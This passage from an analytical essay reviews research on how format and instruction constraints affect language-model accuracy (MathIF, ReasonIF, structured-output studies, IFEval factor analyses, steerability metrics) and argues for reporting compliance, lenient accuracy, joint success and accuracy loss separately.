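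An experiment with keywords avoids this ambiguity because it measured both compliance and accuracy. Eight models had to include between 1 and 16 given words in their solutions to mathematics problems. On average, they satisfied over 94% of these constraints but solved only 84% of the problems they had previously solved. The models clearly weren't ignoring the instructions, and 84% is well below what the control with longer wording would suggest.

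### Mathematics and compliance

MathIF, the benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, avoids the selection problem by comparing accuracy with and without constraints on all its problems, including those a model got wrong. Each problem comes with one, two or three of 15 checkable constraints, such as a word limit, a required language or a set closing phrase. The study tested 23 open reasoning models, five of which appear here.

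| Model | Satisfied every constraint | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

Of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B complied best with the constraints. Adding constraints lowered accuracy for 21 of the models, by as much as 23 points. One of the two exceptions, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, rarely satisfied all its constraints, so they may have had too little effect on its output to interfere with the task.

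The paper describes this as a trade-off between reasoning and obedience, but its table doesn't show such a trade-off between models. Models that were better at math usually complied more, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between accuracy without constraints and compliance across the 23 models.

The paper also sorts responses by whether they were correct and whether they complied. Few were both correct and compliant, and the researchers conclude that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. But low rates of each would produce this result even without a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was correct on 36.4% of the constrained problems and compliant on 22.1%. If the two were unrelated, only 8% of its responses would be both, 28% would be correct but not compliant, and 14% would be compliant but wrong.

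The evidence from training is better. Training Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions raised its average on five mathematics exams from 13.6% to 23.1% but cut its compliance on MathIF from 16.0% to 7.9%. The trade-off depends on how the model is trained, though. Reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for separating the reasoning from the answer raised the same model's exam average to 24.8% and lowered its compliance only to 14.5%.

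### Constraints on the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about a reasoning model's chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question came with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON, write in capitals, or avoid commas. In one condition the instruction applied to the chain of thought, and in the other to the explanation in the main reply.

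The models followed the constraints 57.3% of the time in the main reply but only 15.6% in the chain of thought, where none of them ever followed an instruction to use JSON or capitals. These figures can't show whether the constraints made the models' answers less accurate, because the study doesn't report accuracy on the same questions without constraints.

A training experiment comes closer. Kwon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose chains of thought they had rewritten to follow the instruction. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After training on a further 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The first drop is only about 12 questions and could be chance, but the total drop is about 27 questions, which is less likely to be chance. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the training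 examples differed from the test questions. Testing the trained model without constraints would show whether it had become worse at the questions in general or only when it had to follow an instruction.

Better compliance didn't always come with lower accuracy. When the models learned that their reasoning had broken the instruction and tried again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, and accuracy rose too. A second attempt would probably help with any question, so this doesn't prove that models can comply without losing accuracy.

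### The dispute over structured output

A prompt can ask for output in JSON or another fixed structure. A developer can also enforce the structure through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that both methods harm reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% when it answered in ordinary text, 49.3% when the prompt prescribed JSON with particular fields, and 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON but left the fields open. On classification tasks, however, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, JSON often did as well as ordinary text or better, perhaps because it kept models to the permitted answers.

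In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained decoding tool Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the study had used different prompts for JSON and ordinary text. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without identifying it or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, and structured output scored higher on all three, by 78% to 77%, 77% to 73% and 44% to 41%.

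The company stood to gain from this result, and the differences are small. The 4-point lead amounts to six questions on a 150-question task. The objection to the prompts is still fair. The two sides were also partly testing different things. Tam and colleagues mostly compared a prompt that requests a format with one that doesn't, while Kurt was mainly concerned with whether enforcing a format does harm once the prompt has asked for it.

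Later tests gave mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) reports that structured output lowered GPT-4o mini's performance on some tasks, but that the result for Gemini 1.5 Flash was less clear. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned ones when they had to generate text.

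#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. The study tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the three reasoning tasks, asking six open models for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement lowered accuracy more in some cases. For example, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points on mathematics when asked to answer in JSON, and 15.6 points when constrained decoding enforced it.

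Their results also show why it is misleading to look only at questions the model answered correctly in ordinary text. About 24% of those answers became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. Accuracy in ordinary text was 61.5%, so about 15 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so around 11 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. A score like SUSTAINSCORE would leave out those 11 because it covers only questions the model first got right.

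Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, did slightly better on average when asked for a format, so simple formats do not always interfere with the task. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4-nano to use XML, it lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose a model has finished reasoning about the constellation question and gives a probability of 60% to the letter C, 25% to the other letters and 15% to the word "The", which would begin a sentence. If a program blocks "The", the probability of C rises to 60 ÷ 85, or about 71%. In general,

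probability of the right answer with blocking = probability without blocking ÷ *Z*,

where *Z* is the share of probability on permitted tokens, multiplied over all the steps of the answer. *Z* is never more than 1, so blocking can't lower the probability of a right answer that the format permits.

The proof assumes strict scoring, where every answer outside the format counts as wrong. Under lenient scoring, the model would score 75% without blocking and 71% with it if the sentence beginning with "The" always named Cassiopeia. The proof also takes the reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover cases where the model has to reason inside the format.

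In their experiments with open models, enforcement matched or beat the same prompt without it. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 points, came from rules that limited the possible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters. Such a rule builds a fact about the answer into the program, so format alone doesn't explain those gains.

Reasoning inside JSON was still sometimes worse. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% reasoning in JSON, and 91.6% when it reasoned freely and another model converted the result. Its JSON scores had a standard deviation of 27 points across three wordings of the prompt, so it must have done very badly with at least one of them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt, as Lee and colleagues do.

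### What causes the losses?

#### Less room to reason

Models do much of their reasoning by writing it out, so a constraint that shortens or rearranges the text can prevent them from reasoning before they answer. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response to the last-letter task, so the reasoning came too late to help. The Japanese bar exam prompt that forbade explanations would have had a similar effect.

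Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted responses were shorter than the same model's ordinary ones, and the median change across all pairs was a drop of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often, over 40% of the time, when the format made a response much shorter or much longer. Harder questions may also produce bigger changes in length, so this alone doesn't show that leaving out reasoning steps caused the errors.

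Letting the model reason before it formats is a better test. Qwen3-32B lost 6 or 7 points on each of the three reasoning tasks without a separate chain of thought, but at most about 1 point with one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar arrangement in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding.

Lee and colleagues also had models answer in ordinary text and convert the answer in a second step. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, but recovered reasoning can't explain the whole gain. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher after the conversion than it did in ordinary text. Copying an answer into JSON can't make it more accurate, so the model must sometimes have solved the question again or supplied an answer that was missing from its first response.

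#### Attention to the constraint

Even with plenty of room to reason, a model might make more mistakes because it is also keeping track of an instruction. The SUSTAINSCORE study looked for this in the models' attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. On mathematics, seven models gave more weight to the constraints in failed responses than in successful ones, and the gap grew towards the end. The paper suggests that too much attention to constraints may disrupt reasoning. But the reasoning may also go wrong first, with the model then turning back to the instructions.

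MathIF tests this with an intervention that adds the word "Wait" to the end of a model's chain of thought and repeats the constraint there. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell much further, from 51.9% to 30.0%. The model had already done its reasoning when the reminder arrived, so a lack of room to reason is an unlikely explanation. But the interruption itself may have caused some of the loss, and a test with a neutral sentence in place of the constraint would show how much.

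#### Marking artefacts

Some apparent interference occurs only because the scoring program can't read the model's answer. In tests by Tam and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K when it answered in ordinary text, but 23.4% when it had to use prescribed JSON fields. Their program couldn't read 60% of its JSON responses on this task, enough to account for most of the drop. They argue that unreadable output wasn't the main reason for such drops, but this is right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON was almost always readable, and not for Claude 3 Haiku on this task.

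Scoring ordinary text was uncertain too. Tam and colleagues used a language model to extract the answers, and Kurt rescored one set of their saved outputs from Llama-3-8B. The score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Differences that large could easily make structured output appear to lower scores when it doesn't, or hide a real drop.

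Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem on MATH-500. Their grading program used SymPy to compare the mathematics but still missed correct answers inside the different kinds of markup. When they used a language model as the judge instead, the measured loss shrank. On writing tasks, they checked whether the judge was lowering scores because responses contained LaTeX code. Removing the code barely changed the scores, so the models did write worse when they had to use LaTeX.

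A marking problem might also explain an odd result in MathIF. In the four models it examines, constraints caused a larger relative drop on GSM8K, its easiest problems, than on the AIME competition problems. One would expect the reverse, because simple arithmetic should leave a model more capacity to follow an instruction. But several of the constraints change how the answer looks, and one requires capitals throughout. If the marking program searches for the lower-case typesetting command that draws a box, a model that follows this instruction could lose the mark for a correct answer.

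## Should instruction following be scored separately from knowledge?

The argument for a separate score has four steps:

1. Users and overseers need to know whether a model will do as it is told.
2. A single accuracy figure can't tell them.
3. Knowledge and instruction following can come apart, so a model that is strong in one may be weak in the other.
4. Improving one takes different work from improving the other.

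The need for a separate score is clearest when a model is one component of a larger system. Purpura and colleagues give the example of a model that has to summarise a business document in under 100 words. A faithful summary of 300 words may be useless to the program that receives it. A separate score is also useful to overseers, because someone who tells a model to log every action or leave a folder alone is relying on it to follow instructions, not on its knowledge of law or chemistry. Keeping to a word limit is weak evidence that a model would obey such instructions, but an overseer has little reason for confidence in a model that often ignores a clear word limit.

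The question can't be answered from accuracy alone, because strict scoring mixes knowledge with instruction following and lenient scoring leaves instruction following out. But a second score would add little if the models that knew the most were also always the best at following instructions, since accuracy would then rank models correctly on both. Much of the case for separate scoring therefore depends on whether models rank differently on the two abilities.

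### Do the most capable models follow instructions best?

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* reports IFEval scores for its 21 models, along with their accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems with no added constraints. The IFEval score is the share of individual constraints that a model satisfied.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 56.1% |
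| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.9% | 64.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 85.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B scores 17 points higher than OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B on IFEval and 16 points lower on mathematics. The first two rows are a closer comparison, because DeepSeek built its version by training the same underlying Llama model on worked reasoning. DeepSeek's version scores 9 points higher than Meta's on mathematics and 14 points lower on IFEval.

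These pairs are hand-picked and don't represent the table as a whole. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between IFEval and mathematics, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It rises to 0.79 if mathematics is replaced by average accuracy over mathematics, code and questions that combine several facts. A model that is better at following instructions is usually better at the other tasks too, as in *FoFo* and MathIF.

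The 21 models form 210 pairs, and in 55 of them, about one in four, the model that is better at mathematics has the lower IFEval score. The correlation between mathematics and IFEval scores also depends heavily on the weaker models. Among the ten models that score above 90% on IFEval, it is about −0.2. Their IFEval scores are all within four points of each other, so that figure is mostly noise and doesn't show that the models best at mathematics are worse at following instructions. But it does mean that mathematics scores don't help identify the best instruction follower in this group.

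Model size probably explains part of the overall correlation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that when researchers infer abilities from benchmark scores, the main "ability" they find is often a stand-in for model size. Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so two quite different skills can rise together. In the table of 21 models, the correlation between IFEval and mathematics is 0.14 among the seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 0.5 among the five with 32 billion. Both figures are below the overall 0.65, as one would expect if size explained part of the correlation, but the groups are too small to be conclusive.

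### Is there a separate factor for instruction following?

Psychologists use factor analysis to infer abilities from test scores. They look for a small number of hidden factors that would explain why people who do well on one test also do well on others. Several researchers have applied the method to language models, and their results seem to conflict.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The study could not include IFEval, a test of instruction following that came out later that year, so its results are not evidence against a separate factor for instruction following.

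*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. This is the best evidence for treating capability as a single thing. Each benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so about 42% would be unexplained for a benchmark near the bottom of the range, and a distinct skill could account for much of that.

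Factor analysis would also have trouble finding a separate instruction-following skill. A factor is something several benchmarks share, so a single test of instruction following can't produce one. The analysis would treat whatever is unique to that test as noise.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, one of which they call "Instruction following & generation". The name isn't direct evidence that the factor measures instruction following, because language models chose it after reading summaries of the tasks most closely tied to the factor. One of those tasks is a version of TruthfulQA, where the main difficulty is avoiding false statements. Maimon and colleagues also assume that the factors are uncorrelated, so their results can't show that instruction following is independent of the other factors.

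#### Evidence from the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard is a better source because IFEval was one of its six benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) began with a statistical model that used one general ability to explain the leaderboard scores. It reports correlations of about −0.21 between IFEval and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and −0.16 between IFEval and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The paper concludes that language models tend to excel at IFEval or at the other two, but not both. That is probably too strong, because the correlations are presumably between the parts of the scores that general ability doesn't explain. If so, a generally strong language model could do well on all three.

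The paper also found that IFEval scores were positively correlated with mathematics scores, and suggested that both tests require a model to handle LaTeX, a typesetting language. A simpler explanation is that, at the time, the leaderboard's mathematics test still required answers to end with a set sentence, so a model good at following formats would have scored higher on both.

Like the single-factor study, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) found one dominant component, which explained 76% of the variation on the leaderboard. It then compared models fine-tuned from the same base model, which removes differences in pretraining, and found three factors: a general ability that draws on every benchmark except IFEval, one that combines IFEval with mathematics, and one that is almost pure mathematics.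 A dominant general factor is therefore compatible with a separate one that mostly tracks instruction following.

They also trained four base models on IFEval itself and tested them on all six benchmarks. This experiment is more convincing than any correlation. The table gives three of the scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Base model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 33 → 33 | 5 → 5 |
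| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 44 → 44 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 53 → 52 | 29 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 41 → 40 | 13 → 12 |

IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points, while MMLU-Pro scores moved by at most one point. Because the models practised on the test, the gains overstate how much their general instruction following improved. Pyatkin and colleagues showed how poorly such gains can carry over to new constraints. But the experiment shows that compliance with IFEval's constraints can improve greatly while performance on a knowledge exam barely changes.

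Mathematics scores rose only for the two Qwen models. Jin and colleagues take this as support for a causal link from instruction following to mathematical reasoning, though they also warn that gains on MATH may partly reflect better instruction following. Their causal model covers only four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, and fits some others poorly.

### Do the remedies differ?

Jin and colleagues found that general ability depends mainly on pretraining compute, while instruction following improves more readily with later training. A developer can therefore probably fix a model that ignores formats much more cheaply than one that knows too little, which may need a bigger pretraining run.

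Training a model on instruction data doesn't always make it better at following instructions. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following*, Zou (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train and attach to an existing model. An adapter trained on instruction data raised a model's score on a numerical reasoning test from 13.3% to 63.2%, but the share of IFEval prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint fell from 25.0% to 14.3%.

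The fall from 25.0% to 14.3% may mean very little, since it would correspond to passing 7 and then 4 prompts out of 28. The lack of any gain on IFEval, alongside a 50-point gain in arithmetic, still needs explaining. The same mismatch appeared with three of the four base models Zou tried. Zou raises the possibility that the adapter learned to give answers in a more regular format, which would make the number easier for a program to find. If so, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning was an improvement in format, as in the training experiments by Xin and colleagues.

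### The case for a joint score

Murthy and colleagues argue for studying knowledge and instruction following together because real requests combine them. A user may ask a model to replace the third item in a list, or to extract a value from a record and use it in the next step. The model can't follow these instructions without understanding the content, so a test that excludes content from the score would miss the failures that users encounter. KCIF's results support this, since models that did well on ordinary exam questions often failed when a simple instruction depended on the answer.

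This is a good argument for tests that combine instruction following and knowledge, but it doesn't justify publishing only the combined score. Murthy and colleagues themselves report the two kinds of error separately.

Another defence of joint scoring is that a capable model should follow the format, so it should lose the mark when it doesn't. The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers took this view, and BenchHub's original scoring reflected it too. Publishing the compliance rate and the lenient accuracy next to the strict score would still penalise format failures, and would also show readers whether a model lost marks for its formatting or for wrong answers.

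A harder objection is that instruction following may not be a single ability either. Models' scores on MOSAIC varied widely from one constraint to another. Zou's adapter did not raise scores on IFEval or IFBench (the test of new constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues), but it did raise them on FollowBench, which defines instruction following more broadly. A single compliance score would therefore hide differences, as a single accuracy score does. It is sensible to report compliance for each type of constraint, as MOSAIC does, and to treat any average as a rough guide.

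Interference is also a problem for complete separation because it prevents any score from measuring knowledge alone. The accuracy lost to interference should be reported separately.

### Measuring how far a model misses

Even detailed compliance rates would leave out most of what users mean when they call a model easy to direct. Chang and colleagues measure this broader quality, steerability, by asking models to rewrite a text.

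They describe each text by four numbers: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Simple formulas calculate these numbers and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The original text, the version the user wants and the version the model produces then become three points in the same space, and the distances between them show what went wrong. The steering error is the distance from the output to the goal. It has two parts:

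miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = error at right angles to that direction ÷ size of the actual change

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read and no more formal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Goal | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.7 |

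The user asked for a change of 0.2 in difficulty and the model changed it by 0.3, so miscalibration is the overshoot of 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5. Formality rose by 0.3 when it should have stayed the same. The text moved 0.42 in total (the square root of 0.3² + 0.3²), so the score for side effects is 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71. The steering error is the square root of 0.1² + 0.3², or about 0.32.

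A program that checked only whether the text had become harder to read would pass this output. One that required a difficulty of exactly 0.5 would fail both this output and an unchanged text. Neither program would detect the formality. Chang and colleagues' measures distinguish all these cases. For example, an unchanged text has no side effects but a miscalibration of 1, because none of the requested change was made.

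The paper's main test has 64 texts with 32 goals each, and every goal changes three of the four attributes. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Its median score for side effects was 0.718, which means a rewritten text moved about as far in directions the user didn't request as in the one they did. The invented example is therefore close to a typical result.

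The same model scored 92.1% on IFEval in tests by Dong and colleagues. The results don't conflict, because a model told to write at least 400 words passes with 410 or 4,000, even if the longer text has become stiff and formal. Mechanical compliance is therefore poor evidence of steerability, although a model that fails at it is unlikely to be very steerable.

Larger models were better calibrated but had almost as many side effects. Telling a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Many of the side effects seem to come from habits learned in training, where difficult texts are often formal. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

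Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for low steering error, using only difficulty and formality. Average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119 and miscalibration from 0.986 to 0.294, but side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. When they rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, side effects fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.463, meaning the model missed the goal by more than the size of the requested change. A developer who tracked only miscalibration could have mistaken the first model for a success, and one who tracked only side effects could have made the same mistake with the second.

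Some of the miscalibration may come from the wording of the prompts, which asked for changes using words such as "slightly" and "much". A model could reasonably interpret these words differently from the researchers. All four attributes can also be calculated with a formula, so the test does not measure whether a user can steer a model's tone or its choice of arguments.

### What a benchmark should report

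Four figures would separate the things that a single accuracy score on an exam benchmark mixes together. To get them, evaluators run each question twice, once with the constraint and once without, and mark the answers leniently both times. A program separately checks whether each constrained response is in the required form.

Evaluators should measure the loss of accuracy across all questions, including those the model first got wrong, because Lee and colleagues found that a format request can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Each figure needs a margin of error, and the report should state how many constraints each prompt contained. *Instruction Capacity* points out that no existing work gives a single comparable number for the instruction load a model can handle, so a compliance rate measured with one constraint doesn't establish how well the model performs with ten.

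The two imaginary models that tied under strict scoring show what the figures add. With the format instruction, Model A answered 90% of questions correctly and followed the format on 70%, while Model B answered 70% correctly and followed the format on 90%. Suppose that without the instruction, Model A would have answered 94% correctly and Model B 71%.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
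|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient accuracy | Right answers in any form, without the constraint | 94% | 71% |
| Compliance | Responses in the required form, right or wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Joint success | Right answers in the required form | 63% | 63% |
| Accuracy lost under constraint | Lenient accuracy without the constraint minus lenient accuracy with it | 4 points | 1 point |

If a developer could train both models to follow the format every time without affecting their answers, A's joint success would rise to 90% and B's to only 70%.
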